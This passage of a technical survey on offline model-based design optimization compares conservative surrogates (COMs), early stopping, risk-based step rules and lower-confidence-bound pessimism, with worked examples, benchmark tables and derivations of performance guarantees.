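| Hartmann, mean | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Hartmann, median | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
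| Hartmann, best | 0.28 | 2.59 | 2.68 | 3.72 |
| TF Bind 8, mean | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TF Bind 8, best | 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.991 |

Chen and colleagues plotted the surrogates for the Hartmann function and found that the COMs surface was mostly accurate but too low in places, which created false peaks that could trap a search. They speculate that the constraint was too strong. The typical COMs search ended at 1.03, less than half of what ROMO achieved.

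However, removing the conservatism did not solve the problem, since plain gradient ascent did slightly worse than COMs. ROMO is also conservative. It makes a reference prediction from the values of measured designs similar to the current one, and discourages surrogate predictions above that reference. Its advantage may therefore come from more accurate predictions rather than less conservatism. A direct test would train COMs with several values of τ and count how many searches end at false peaks, but the published comparison is between different methods.

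The TF Bind 8 result fits the argument better. COMs averaged 0.04 less than plain gradient ascent, a difference of more than twice the standard deviation across runs for either method. The dataset contains half of all possible sequences, so the surrogate may have had few large errors for the penalty to correct. But the best designs from the two methods were almost equally good, so an engineer who could test every candidate and keep the best would have lost very little by using COMs.

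## Optimization steps and early stopping as limits on movement

An engineer can also limit movement by stopping the search after a set number of steps, which is called early stopping. It requires no change to the surrogate or to how the search scores designs. Every gradient ascent method uses some version of it, because every search has to end.

### How far T steps can move a design

Each step of gradient ascent moves the design by η times the length of the surrogate's gradient. If the gradient is never longer than G along the path, no step is longer than ηG, and the whole search can move the design at most

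‖x_T − x₀‖ ≤ ηTG

The design moves the maximum distance, ηTG, only if every gradient has length G and points in the same direction. Because T and η limit this distance, they are regularization settings even in a method with no penalty.

The bound also limits the possible harm. If the true objective changes by at most L per unit of distance, the final design can be at most LηTG worse than the starting one. But L is unknown offline, and the ruined D'Kitty robot shows that it can be large.

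The bound depends on T and η only through their product. Taking twice as many steps of half the size gives nearly the same design, as long as the steps are small. The step size must also be small enough for the search to follow the surrogate's slope, which an engineer can check without the true objective. The Design-Bench paper (Trabucco et al.) recommends a step size at which each step still raises the prediction, but it gives no comparable test for the number of steps.

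The third quantity, G, depends on the surrogate. If two surrogates fit the data equally well but one is steeper away from the data, T steps move a design further on the steeper one. An engineer could avoid this by measuring ‖xₜ − x₀‖ during the search and stopping at a fixed distance, but would still not know the right distance.

Conservative objective models (COMs) limit the slope as well as the number of steps. If the steps are small, the rise in the prediction is about η times the sum of the squared gradient lengths. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

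average distance moved ≤ √(ηTR)

where R is the average rise that the threshold τ limits. For continuous tasks, Trabucco and colleagues use τ = 0.5, T = 50 and η = 0.05√d, where d is the number of variables. With Superconductor's 86 variables, the average movement during training is therefore at most about 3.4. By comparison, two materials in the dataset are typically about √(2 × 86), or 13.1, apart, since each variable has a standard deviation of 1. The bound is an average over all the starting designs, so the final search, which starts from the best one, may go further.

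### The worked example in steps

In the earlier example, the true gain at distance r is 2r − r² and the surrogate predicts 2r. The surrogate's slope is 2 everywhere, so with η = 0.05 each step moves the design by 0.1.

| Steps T | Distance r | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | −15 |

The true gain peaks after 10 steps and falls to zero by 20. Any number of steps T from 5 to 15 keeps at least three quarters of the best possible gain, so T does not have to be exact, but 50 steps would leave the design much worse than the starting point. With a step size of 0.01, however, 50 steps would be the best choice.

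### When stopping early equals a penalty

Now suppose the search also subtracts the penalty λr² from the prediction. The slope it climbs is 2 − 2λr, and each step gives

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η(2 − 2λrₜ) = (1 − 2ηλ)rₜ + 2η

Starting from r₀ = 0, this adds up to

r_T = (1/λ)(1 − (1 − 2ηλ)^T)

If 2ηλ is between 0 and 1, the distance grows with each step toward 1/λ, where the penalty stops the search. As λ approaches 0, the formula becomes r_T = 2ηT, the distance without a penalty. The table shows the true gain for several combinations, again with η = 0.05.

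| Penalty weight λ | 10 steps | 50 steps | No step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −15 | no lower limit |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | −2.5 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With 10 steps, the penalty weight hardly matters, because the search ends before the penalty is needed. When λ = 1, the penalty stops the search within the first few dozen steps, so allowing more steps makes little difference. Either setting can therefore protect against a bad choice of the other, but a test of one can be misleading if the other is already limiting the search. For example, an engineer who varied λ with T fixed at 10 might conclude that the method was robust to λ, when the step limit had kept the results close together.

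An unpenalized search that stops after T steps ends at 2ηT, and a penalized search that runs until it stops moving ends at 1/λ. The two designs are the same when

λ = 1/(2ηT)

Ten steps therefore correspond to λ = 1, 20 steps to λ = 0.5, and 50 steps to λ = 0.2. The match holds in any number of dimensions if the surrogate is linear. Its gradient g is then constant, so stopping early gives x₀ + ηTg, and penalizing the squared distance from x₀ gives x₀ + g/(2λ).

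### What breaks the match

On a curved surrogate, the two limits restrict different directions. Suppose that along one direction the surrogate has slope a at the start and bends downward with curvature c, so that it predicts a gain of ar − cr²/2. From the start to the surrogate's own peak is a distance of a/c. The two methods cover these fractions of it:

- stopping after T steps: 1 − (1 − ηc)^T
- a squared-distance penalty: c/(c + 2λ)

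A single value of λ can make the fractions equal for only one curvature. For example, two directions might both have a slope of 2, with one straight (c = 0) and the other curved (c = 4). Ten steps of size 0.05 move the design by 1 in the straight direction and 0.45 in the curved one. A penalty with λ = 1 also gives 1 in the straight direction but only 0.33 in the curved one. Matching the 0.45 in the curved direction would take λ ≈ 0.24, which would move the design by about 4.2 in the straight direction.

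Stopping early lets the design move nearly all the way to the surrogate's peak in sharply curved directions and holds it back mainly in flat ones. Neither kind of direction is safer in general, because a sharp bend in the surrogate may reflect a real peak that is clear from the data, or it may be an error.

A neural network can also bend upward, so its slope grows as the search moves. With a slope of 2 and a curvature of −4, ten steps move the design by 2.6. A penalty with λ = 1 never stops the search, because the prediction grows faster than the penalty. On a surrogate with several peaks, the best penalized design may lie beyond a valley that gradient ascent does not cross. In all these cases, no single formula converts a number of steps into a penalty weight, or the reverse.

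### Early stopping in training and in design

Statisticians use the same two fractions to compare early stopping with ridge regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty of ½κ‖w‖² to half the squared error to keep the model's parameter vector w small. In a direction where this halved error has curvature s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + κ) of the ordinary regression estimate. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after k steps of size η keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)^k.

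With small steps and ηk = 1/κ, these fractions are close but not equal. When s is a tenth of κ, they are 9.1% for ridge and 9.5% for early stopping. They are 50% and 63% when s = κ, and 91% and almost 100% when s is ten times κ. Early stopping in regression therefore acts roughly like a ridge penalty, and fewer steps correspond to a stronger penalty.

The algebra is the same for a design search, but early stopping there limits how far the design moves from x₀ with the model fixed, whereas in regression it limits how far the model's parameters move from their starting values. An engineer chooses both when to stop training the surrogate and when to stop the search. Training for longer may give the surrogate steeper slopes, so that each step of the search moves the design further.

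The more important difference is how an engineer can choose when to stop. In regression, the engineer can set some measured designs aside, track the model's error on them, and stop training when that error starts to rise. The engineer cannot do this for the search, because the designs it reaches have no measurements.

Training epochs and ascent steps are easy to confuse in COMs because both are set to 50. Trabucco and colleagues train the surrogate for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and use 50 ascent steps both during that training and in the final search. The two step counts have to match, but the number of epochs can differ from them.

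### Why COMs uses the same number of steps twice

A search of 200 steps could reach designs where COMs training had never lowered the predictions, and the surrogate might overestimate those designs as badly as an ordinary surrogate would. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps in the search as in training, to keep it where the surrogate is conservative.

Matching the step counts does not guarantee that the search stays in this region. The surrogate changes during training, so the designs that 50 steps of ascent reach early in training differ from those reached at the end. The penalty also applies only to the last design of each ascent, not to the intermediate ones. With a linear surrogate, lowering the prediction at the end of the path lowers it along the whole path, but a neural network can still have a false peak partway along it.

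For plain gradient ascent, training the surrogate gives no basis for choosing the number of steps. Design-Bench uses 200 steps by convention, and the results suggest that this suits some tasks much better than others. The best score rises from 0.439 among the starting designs to 0.977 in TF Bind 8, but falls from 0.565 to 0.293 in Ant, where the best starting design scored nearly twice as high as the best optimized one. Trabucco and colleagues list the number of steps among the choices to which gradient ascent is sensitive.

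### How true value changes with the number of steps

To compare COMs with plain gradient ascent, Trabucco and colleagues evaluated the designs with the oracle after every step, purely for analysis. Plain gradient ascent could reach good designs with a hand-picked number of steps, but further steps soon made them worse. In both cases they plotted, designs from COMs reached a high value and stayed there.

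This implies that an ordinary surrogate can lead to good designs, and that much of the difficulty is knowing which step's design to submit. It also implies that COMs makes the choice of T less important, which is an advantage even if its best design is no better than the best one the plain search passes through.

However, a flat curve does not show that the search has stopped in the right place. In the worked example with λ = 2, the true gain settles at 0.75 however many steps follow, although a gain of 1 was possible. A search that never left its starting design would also have a flat curve. Stability is useful only if the value is also high, and an engineer working offline can see whether a design has stopped moving but not how good it is.

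### SOO-Bench's measure of stability

Qian and colleagues built SOO-Bench around this problem. They define stability as the ability to surpass the dataset consistently, and by as much as possible, throughout the optimization. The indicator they propose has two parts. Let S be the sum of the true values f(xₜ) over T steps, and let x_best be the best measured design. Then

OI = S / (T · f(x_best))

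SI = S / (T · maxₜ f(xₜ))

SO = 2 · OI · SI / (OI + SI)

The optimality indicator, OI, compares the average value along the path with the value of the best measured design. The stability indicator, SI, compares that average with the value of the best design the search found. Their harmonic mean, SO, is high only if both are high.

Suppose the best measured design has a value of 10 and the search in the worked example runs for 20 steps. The value of the current design rises to 11 and then falls back to 10, averaging about 10.67. This gives OI = 1.07, SI = 0.97 and SO = 1.02. If the search never moved, all three would be 1, so the search that moved gets the higher SO even though its final design is no better than its starting one. This ranking is reasonable if the engineer might stop at any step, but not if the search always runs to the end. After 50 steps, OI falls to 0.65 and SI to 0.59.

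Qian and colleagues also use a weighted version that emphasizes OI early in the search and SI later. By the last of 150 steps, it depends almost entirely on SI. The table shows results for a route to Saturn with 22 variables, where value is again minus the total velocity change. They withheld the best half of the routes, and the best remaining route had a value of −356.7. Each entry is the best of 128 candidates, averaged over eight runs.

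| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Weighted indicator at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-mentoring | −53.6 | −54.6 | −56.4 | 0.99 |
| ARCOO | −59.2 | −59.6 | −59.5 | 0.98 |
| Bayesian optimization | −95.6 | −109.7 | −88.9 | 0.93 |
| CCDDEA | −153 | −2,610 | −3,710 | −1.67 |
| CbAS | −356.7 | −356.7 | −356.7 | 1.00 |

Tri-mentoring trains three surrogates that correct one another by majority vote, and ARCOO adjusts its steps to the estimated risk. CbAS, which samples designs from a generative model, never improved on the best measured route, but it gets the highest weighted score because a method that returns the same design at every step is perfectly stable. The weighted score is therefore a poor way to rank methods at the end of a search unless the reader also looks at the values themselves.

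Qian and colleagues' results only partly support their finding that most methods declined between steps 100 and 150. On the four unconstrained spacecraft tasks with the best half of the data withheld, the average value fell between these steps in 11 of 20 comparisons, rose in eight and stayed the same in one. These comparisons exclude CbAS, which never changed, and CMA-ES, which was too slow to run past step 50. Many of the changes are also small. Tri-mentoring's decline of 1.8 on the Saturn route, for example, is well within the variation between its runs, which have a standard deviation of about 7.

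Extra steps clearly affected some methods much more than others. Tripling the number of steps hardly affected Tri-mentoring or ARCOO on this task, but it made CCDDEA's candidates far worse, though at step 50 they had been much better than the best measured route. The benchmark does not include plain gradient ascent, so these results cannot show how quickly the simplest search goes wrong. The meaning of a step also varies by method (it is a gradient update in ARCOO and a generation of candidates in CCDDEA), so equal numbers of steps do not imply equal movement.

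### Replacing the stopping time with a risk estimate

Some recent methods try to avoid choosing T by making each step depend on how risky the current design seems. ARCOO trains a second model that assigns an energy E(x) to each design, low for designs that resemble the data and high for risky ones. To get examples of risky designs, it starts from measured designs and takes 64 noisy steps up the surrogate. In the version that Qian and colleagues tested, the search multiplies the surrogate's gradient by

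R(x) = m · (E_risky − E(x)) / (E_risky − E_good)

where E_risky and E_good are the average energies of the risky designs and of good measured ones, and m is 0.2. The multiplier equals m at a typical good design and shrinks as the energy rises. It reaches zero at the energy of a typical risky design and is negative beyond that, so the search turns back.

In the worked example, this is the same as a distance penalty. Suppose the energy rises in proportion to r and the risky designs lie at distance ρ. The multiplier is then m(1 − r/ρ), so the search climbs a slope proportional to 2 − 2r/ρ. The penalty λr² with λ = 1/ρ gives the same slope, and the search settles at distance ρ. The search can run for as long as the engineer likes, but the engineer still limits how far it moves by choosing the number of noisy steps. That number determines ρ, so it plays much the same role as T.

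Zhu, Lu and colleagues, in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management* (2025), extend this approach to problems where some designs are not allowed. They argue that the results of earlier methods depend heavily on when the search stops, and that a search should offer good designs whenever it ends. Their method, COOREM, estimates two risks separately: that a design is far from the data and that it violates a constraint. There are four cases:

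- If both risks are low, the search takes a normal step.
- If the design is near the data but probably violates a constraint, the search takes a large step to leave the forbidden region quickly.
- If the design is far from the data but seems to satisfy the constraints, the search takes a small step back, because the constraint estimate may be wrong there.
- If both risks are high, the search steps back.

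COOREM still has a setting, expressed as a fraction of the maximum of a factor like R, that determines how risky a design may become before the search reverses. To justify producing risky designs by noisy ascent, Zhu and colleagues use a bound on average overestimation that grows with the total variation distance between those designs and the data. But a growing upper bound does not show that the error grows. They also represent the data as a set of separate points, which means the total variation distance reaches its maximum as soon as noise moves the designs. The bound is then the same after one noisy step as after many, so it cannot help decide how many to use.

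The evidence for risk-based steps is encouraging but uneven. Zhu and colleagues report that COOREM could outperform online methods, which have access to the true objective, on some space missions. Qian and colleagues tested a simpler constrained version of ARCOO, which averages the multipliers for the two risks, on three constrained missions. After 50 steps, it had roughly tripled the value of the best measured design on one mission, from about 36,000 to 111,000. It made almost no difference on another (−75.1 in both cases), and on the third its designs averaged −650, compared with −347 for the best measured design. The risk estimate did not prevent this decline, and an engineer without access to the true objective would have had no way to notice it.

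## Performance guarantees from pessimistic estimates

Penalties, step limits and risk estimates restrict how far a search moves, but none guarantees that the final design is good. Even Proposition 1 for COMs bounds only the average overestimation. A guarantee about the chosen design requires an estimate, σ(x), of how wrong the surrogate could be at each design x.

Pessimism means choosing designs by a lower bound on their value instead of a best guess. The usual bound is the lower confidence bound (LCB):

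f̂(x) − λσ(x)

The engineer sets the regularization strength λ, and the search returns the design x̂ with the highest LCB.

### The argument step by step

The main premise is that, with high probability, the surrogate's error is at most a fixed multiple κ of σ at every design simultaneously:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ κσ(x) for all x

The engineer chooses λ, but κ is a property of the surrogate and its uncertainty estimate. The argument also assumes that the search finds the design with the highest LCB.

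Now compare x̂ with any rival design x. Adding and subtracting the two predictions gives

f(x) − f(x̂) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

By the main premise, the surrogate underestimates the rival by at most κσ(x) and overestimates the chosen design by at most κσ(x̂). Since x̂ has the highest LCB, the rival's prediction exceeds that of x̂ by at most λσ(x) − λσ(x̂). Adding these limits gives

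f(x) − f(x̂) ≤ (κ + λ)σ(x) + (κ − λ)σ(x̂)

If λ is at least κ, the last term is zero or negative, which leaves

f(x) − f(x̂) ≤ (κ + λ)σ(x)

The chosen design therefore falls short of any rival by at most (κ + λ) times the rival's uncertainty. If λ is below κ, the bound also includes the term (κ − λ)σ(x̂), and the argument does not ensure that this term is small. A search with little pessimism tends to pick overestimated designs, and the largest overestimates can occur where σ is large. For the greedy choice, λ = 0, the bound is κσ(x) + κσ(x̂), so a guarantee made in advance requires σ to be small at every design the search might return.

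Raising λ makes the bound depend more on the rival's uncertainty and less on that of the chosen design, x̂. In the worst case x̂ is the most uncertain design of all, so raising λ tightens the bound until λ reaches κ and loosens it after that. The best worst-case bound is therefore 2κσ(x), at λ = κ. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the λ = κ case for sequential decision problems, which include choosing a design as the special case with one decision.

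### An example with three designs

Suppose κ = 2 and the engineer can choose among three designs. Design A is well known, B is a modest change, and C is far from the data. In the table, the floor is the prediction minus 2σ and the ceiling is the prediction plus 2σ.

| Design | Prediction | σ | Floor | Ceiling | Highest LCB when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 | λ is above 4 |
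| B | 1.4 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.7 | λ is between about 1.52 and 4 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 5.4 | λ is below about 1.52 |

At λ = κ = 2, the LCB equals the floor, so the search returns B, the design with the highest guaranteed value. The general bound allows B to be worse than A by up to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. In the table, however, B's floor equals A's ceiling, so B cannot be worse than A if the premise holds. The general bound is looser because it must hold for all possible predictions.

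The LCB protects against choosing a bad design, but the bound hardly limits how much better C might be. If C is worth 5.4 and B is worth 1.1, choosing B loses 4.3. Choosing C can lose at most 1.1, which happens if C is worth 0.6 and B is worth 1.7. An engineer who wants the highest guaranteed value should therefore choose B, but one who wants to minimize the largest possible loss relative to the best design should choose C.

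Values of λ far above κ create another problem. If the candidates also include a design D with a prediction of 0.2 and a σ of 0.01, D has the highest LCB when λ exceeds 20, although its ceiling of 0.22 is far below A's floor. A very strong LCB penalty selects the design whose value is known most precisely, even if that value is poor, whereas a very strong distance penalty returns the search to its starting design.

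### Why overestimation and underestimation matter differently

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, start from a more general result. For any function f̂ that a search maximizes in place of f, the shortfall from the best design x* is at most

minₓ {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + maxₓ [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The minimum is small if there is at least one good design that f̂ does not underestimate by much, but the maximum is small only if f̂ overestimates no design by much. Pessimism reduces overestimation but increases underestimation, which is worthwhile as long as one good design keeps a high score.

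Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 options that each either succeed or fail. The first succeeds 99% of the time, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time, and the data contain one trial of each. At least one of these poor options will almost certainly have succeeded in its only trial, giving it a perfect record. A greedy algorithm would then pick a poor option over the first one.

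To apply the LCB here, let σ be 1/√n for an option with n trials, which makes it 0.01 for the first option and 1 for the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, all 1,000 options satisfy the premise with 95% probability when κ ≈ 2.3. But if the first option's observed success rate is 0.99, any λ above about 0.01 selects it. The pessimism required for a guarantee can therefore be hundreds of times what a particular problem needs.

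Pessimism also has to vary between designs to change which one is selected. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting a large constant from every estimate would make them all underestimates, but the same option would still have the highest score. Likewise, if σ(x) is the same everywhere, the LCB selects the greedy design for every λ.

Buckman and colleagues describe the amount of pessimism by a setting α between 0 and 1, which corresponds to λ/κ. Their bound multiplies the rival's uncertainty by 1 + α and the largest uncertainty anywhere by 1 − α. The rival's uncertainty cannot exceed the largest, so increasing α never loosens the bound, and α = 1 always gives a bound at least as tight as any other value. The bound therefore does not imply their statement that the best value generally lies between the extremes, though intermediate values may still do better on real problems, which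 are seldom as bad as the worst case.

### Coverage

The guarantee is useful only if at least one good design has a small σ, which is what coverage means here. That design need not be the best one. If a design is 0.3 worse than the best and has κσ(x) = 0.1, then an LCB search with λ = κ comes within 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 of the best, even if the engineer doesn't know in advance which design is well covered.

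Poor coverage of bad designs doesn't weaken the guarantee. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the bound is the one an engineer would want after learning which design was best. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, compare bounds with and without pessimism for rules that choose actions from recorded experience. Pessimism makes the main term depend on the variance of whichever good rule is used for comparison, rather than on the variance of the worst-estimated rule.

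No method can fully avoid depending on coverage. Jin and colleagues prove that for any method there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected shortfall is at least a constant times the uncertainty at the best design. Their LCB method matches this limit up to a factor that grows with the number of features.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the LCB works in its example partly because the best option appears often in the data. In Design-Bench, by contrast, most tasks withhold the top designs. The LCB can still be useful on those tasks if the objective is a sum of separate contributions. If the data give independent estimates of eight contributions, each with a standard error of 0.1, the estimated total for an untested combination has a standard error of 0.1 × √8, or about 0.28.

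Gathering enough data to make σ small everywhere is rarely realistic. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) shows that, for a common class of functions with smoothness ν and d variables, the number of noisy measurements needed to get within ε of the maximum grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν). This holds even if the engineer chooses each point after seeing the earlier results. With ν = 2.5 and the 60 variables of the Ant task, the exponent is 26, so halving ε multiplies the lower bound by about 67 million.

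For some problems, no practical dataset gives good coverage. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* reviews a counterpart to the proof about convex functions, for the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain as many elements as possible. The proof shows that no method can reliably find a choice within a constant factor of the best from a reasonable number of random samples, whatever their distribution. Given the LCB guarantee, any valid σ must therefore be large at every near-optimal choice, because otherwise maximizing the LCB would find one.

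### The guarantee against the best measured design

Let x_b be the best measured design. For λ ≥ κ, taking it as the rival gives

f(x̂) ≥ f(x_b) − (κ + λ)σ(x_b)

If the measurement is exact and σ(x_b) = 0, the chosen design x̂ cannot be worse than the best measured design x_b. It may not be better, since x̂ may be x_b itself. An improvement is guaranteed if the floor f̂(x̂) − κσ(x̂) exceeds f(x_b), which the engineer can check. In the three-design example, if A is worth exactly 1.0, B is better by at least 0.1.

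The floor can be much more informative than the bound on the shortfall. In the earlier example, where the surrogate predicts a gain of 2r and the true gain is 2r − r², an ideal uncertainty estimate is σ = r², with κ = 1. Setting λ = 1 then gives the best possible design, at r = 1. The bound allows a shortfall of 2, twice the maximum gain, while the floor guarantees the full gain of 1.

If measurements are noisy, the highest recorded value tends to overestimate the design's true performance because it was selected for being the highest, and the same is true of the highest prediction. The engineer should therefore use the lower confidence bound (LCB) for that design rather than its recorded value.

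### Linear models with different confidence sets

Suppose the objective is linear in d known features φ(x), so that f(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ for an unknown vector θ. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, build a set of parameter vectors around the least-squares estimate θ̂ that probably contains θ. They score each design by its lowest value under any vector in the set. If the set contains θ, these lower bounds hold for all designs at once, however many there are.

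The shape of the set determines σ. Let v(x) = Σ^(−1/2)φ(x), where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data, so that v(x) is long if x points in a direction with little data. With n measurements and probability 1 − δ, the shortfall from the best design x* is at most

d^(1/p) · √(8 ln(d/δ)/n) · ‖v(x*)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

A ball-shaped set (p = 2) gives a factor of √d‖v‖₂, and a box-shaped set (p = ∞) gives ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The box's factor is never larger than the ball's, and it is ten times smaller when there are 100 features and v has only one nonzero entry.

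However, the advantage of the box depends on the coordinates. Rotating the features leaves the designs and the objective the same but can change ‖v‖₁ by a factor of up to √d, which would remove the whole advantage in this example. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An engineer would need some reason to think that the chosen features, rather than mixtures of them, are the natural ones.

### Gaussian processes

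A Gaussian process treats the true objective as a random smooth function and calculates a prediction and a σ(x) for every design. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, analyze optimization from a fixed dataset with such a model. For any one design, with probability 1 − δ, they bound the error by κσ(x) + b, where

κ = 2R√(ln(4/δ)/(nτ)) + ‖f*‖

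Here R is the size of the measurement noise, τ is a smoothing setting, and f* is an approximation to the true objective f that the model can represent. The norm ‖f*‖ is larger when f* is taller or rougher. The remaining error, b, arises because the model may be unable to represent f exactly. It is roughly the largest difference between f and f*, multiplied by an amplification factor of at least about 1.

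Maran and Szepesvári apply this to the greedy choice and get a bound that contains the largest σ among all the candidates. For an LCB search with λ ≥ κ, the three-part proof gives a bound of (κ + λ)σ(x) + 2b, provided κ is large enough to cover all candidates. Pessimism therefore removes the dependence on the worst-covered design but does not reduce b, because σ does not measure it.

Their main result is that the amplification can be much smaller than earlier bounds suggested. With one variable and under suitable conditions, it grows only logarithmically as the smoothing decreases. With m variables, the bound is a logarithm raised to the power 2m − 1, so the exponent is 15 for eight variables. In the standard case that meets their conditions, the functions are periodic and the data are spread uniformly over the design space, unlike the data in most design datasets. They also assume that the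 measured designs are independent random draws. Jin and colleagues allow designs chosen in response to earlier results, which is more realistic for records from a laboratory campaign.

### Diffusion models

Some design methods that do not use an LCB also have performance guarantees. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into designs resembling its training data. In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) label a large set of unmeasured designs with a surrogate's predictions, train a diffusion model on the labeled designs, and generate designs for a target value a. Raising a reduces conservatism, which is the opposite of the effect of raising λ.

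For an objective that is linear on the low-dimensional space containing the data, the gap between the target value a and the average true value of the generated designs can be bounded. The gap includes the surrogate's error, the loss from designs that leave this space, and the diffusion model's own error. In a special case, the bound on the diffusion model's error grows in proportion to a when a is below the dimension of the space, but in proportion to a² when a is above it, where the data cover the target poorly.

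If this quadratic error dominates and equals ca², the guaranteed average value is a − ca², which rises until a = 1/(2c) and then falls. The bound has the same shape as the frontier, but the engineer cannot calculate where it peaks because the theory doesn't specify the constants in c. c falls with the sixth root of the number of unlabeled designs, so halving c takes 64 times as many designs. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the right target depends heavily on coverage.

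### How large κ has to be

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that σ is valid at every design simultaneously. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ(x), κ = 2 covers any one design with about 95% probability. But the search selects x̂ because of its prediction, so a calculation for a design fixed in advance does not apply. A standard correction raises κ to about 4.1 for 1,000 candidates and about 5.5 for a million.

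Even this modest growth can change which design is chosen. If A, B and C are the leading designs among 1,000 candidates, setting λ = κ ≈ 4.1 selects A, the known design, instead of B. The engineer gives up the improvement only because the guarantee has to cover more designs.

For linear models, κ can be much larger. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) describes a method that uses √(5d ln(1/δ)) as the multiplier. With δ = 0.05 and d = 86 features (the number of variables in Superconductor), the multiplier is about 36.

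Wang and colleagues treat their pessimism weight, λ, as a setting to tune in practice, as earlier researchers did because the theoretical values may be too loose. Tuning λ may lead to better designs, but the guarantee then applies only if λ is at least κ. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning requires trying the resulting choices in the real environment, which an offline problem does not allow.

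### Uncertainty estimates far from the data

With fixed settings, a Gaussian process's σ depends on where the measured designs are but not on their values. Take a common version with one exact measurement, a prior standard deviation of 1, and a length scale ℓ, the distance over which the objective varies. At distance r from the measured design,

σ = √(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))

With a length scale of ℓ = 1, the predictive standard deviation σ is 0.80 at a distance of 1 from the data, 0.99 at a distance of 2, and levels off at 1. The prediction returns to the prior mean, so the lower confidence bound (LCB) is low for distant designs and the search tends to stay near the data.

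This behavior is helpful, but it does not make σ valid. With ℓ = 2, the model assumes slow variation and σ at a distance of 1 is only 0.47, so σ will understate the error if the true objective changes abruptly. This could happen with a design like the ruined D'Kitty robot. The data also cannot put an upper limit on ‖f*‖, because the objective could have a deep pit where no design has been measured. Jin and colleagues' version for these models assumes such a limit.

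*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) draws models at random from those that are plausible given the data and a prior, which avoids the need to choose a penalty. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for every possible true model.

An ensemble, a group of separately trained surrogates, can be wrong in a way that no λ corrects. In the earlier example, the true gain is 2r − r². If every surrogate in the ensemble is a straight line, and their slopes have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then the ensemble's σ is 0.1r, but the error of its average prediction is r². With κ = 2, the premise fails at any distance beyond 0.2.

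The LCB for the gain is (2 − 0.1λ)r, which increases with r without limit when λ is below 20. If λ is above 20, the search never leaves its starting design. No setting makes the search stop at the true peak, r = 1, because all the surrogates miss the curvature and their disagreement doesn't reflect it. Ensembles can also be too cautious, as in the GB1 experiment.

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to calculate a valid and informative uncertainty estimate for a neural network, and that ensembles lacked a good theoretical justification. Later guarantees have come with strong conditions. *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (2021) extends the pessimism bound to neural networks, but one of its error terms shrinks only with roughly the sixth root of the network's width. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) proves that its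 ensemble-based estimate is a lower bound if a specified event occurs, and the ensemble must include prior knowledge of the environment.

A cruder option is to base σ on the distance to the nearest measured design. If the surrogate matches exact measurements, and the true objective and the surrogate change by at most L and L̂ per unit of distance, then the surrogate's error is at most (L + L̂) times that distance. Buckman and colleagues show that methods that penalize departures from the data-collecting behavior are also pessimistic, with a trivial and very loose uncertainty estimate. Their penalty does not disappear as data accumulate, so these methods may never reach the best choice.

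The experiments fit this account fairly well. In a small grid world, where uncertainty could be based on counts, the method that used those counts did best. Experiments with neural networks on four simple video games had to use the cruder penalty, which worked well when the data came from a good player and usually allowed some improvement when the data were more varied. In one game, Freeway, the penalized method barely improved on imitating the recorded player, while the method with no pessimism was nearly optimal on some of the same datasets.

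## Why no level of caution is best on every problem

The LCB guarantee limits how far the chosen design can fall short of a well-covered rival, but it does not show that pessimism finds better designs than other rules, because those rules have guarantees too. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared the alternatives in a very simple setting. An engineer must choose one of k unrelated options. Option i has n_i noisy measurements with an average of μ̂_i, and its true value lies between 0 and 1. The noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer picks the option with the highest

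μ̂_i + α/√n_i

A negative α gives an LCB, and α = 0 gives the greedy choice. A positive α gives an upper confidence bound (UCB), an optimistic rule that favors options with few measurements. A UCB seems odd to use when no test will follow.

Let β = √(2 ln(k/δ)), where δ is a small probability. With high probability, every true value is within β/√n_i of its average. Xiao and colleagues therefore use α = −β for the pessimistic rule and α = β for the optimistic one.

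### The same guarantee in the worst case

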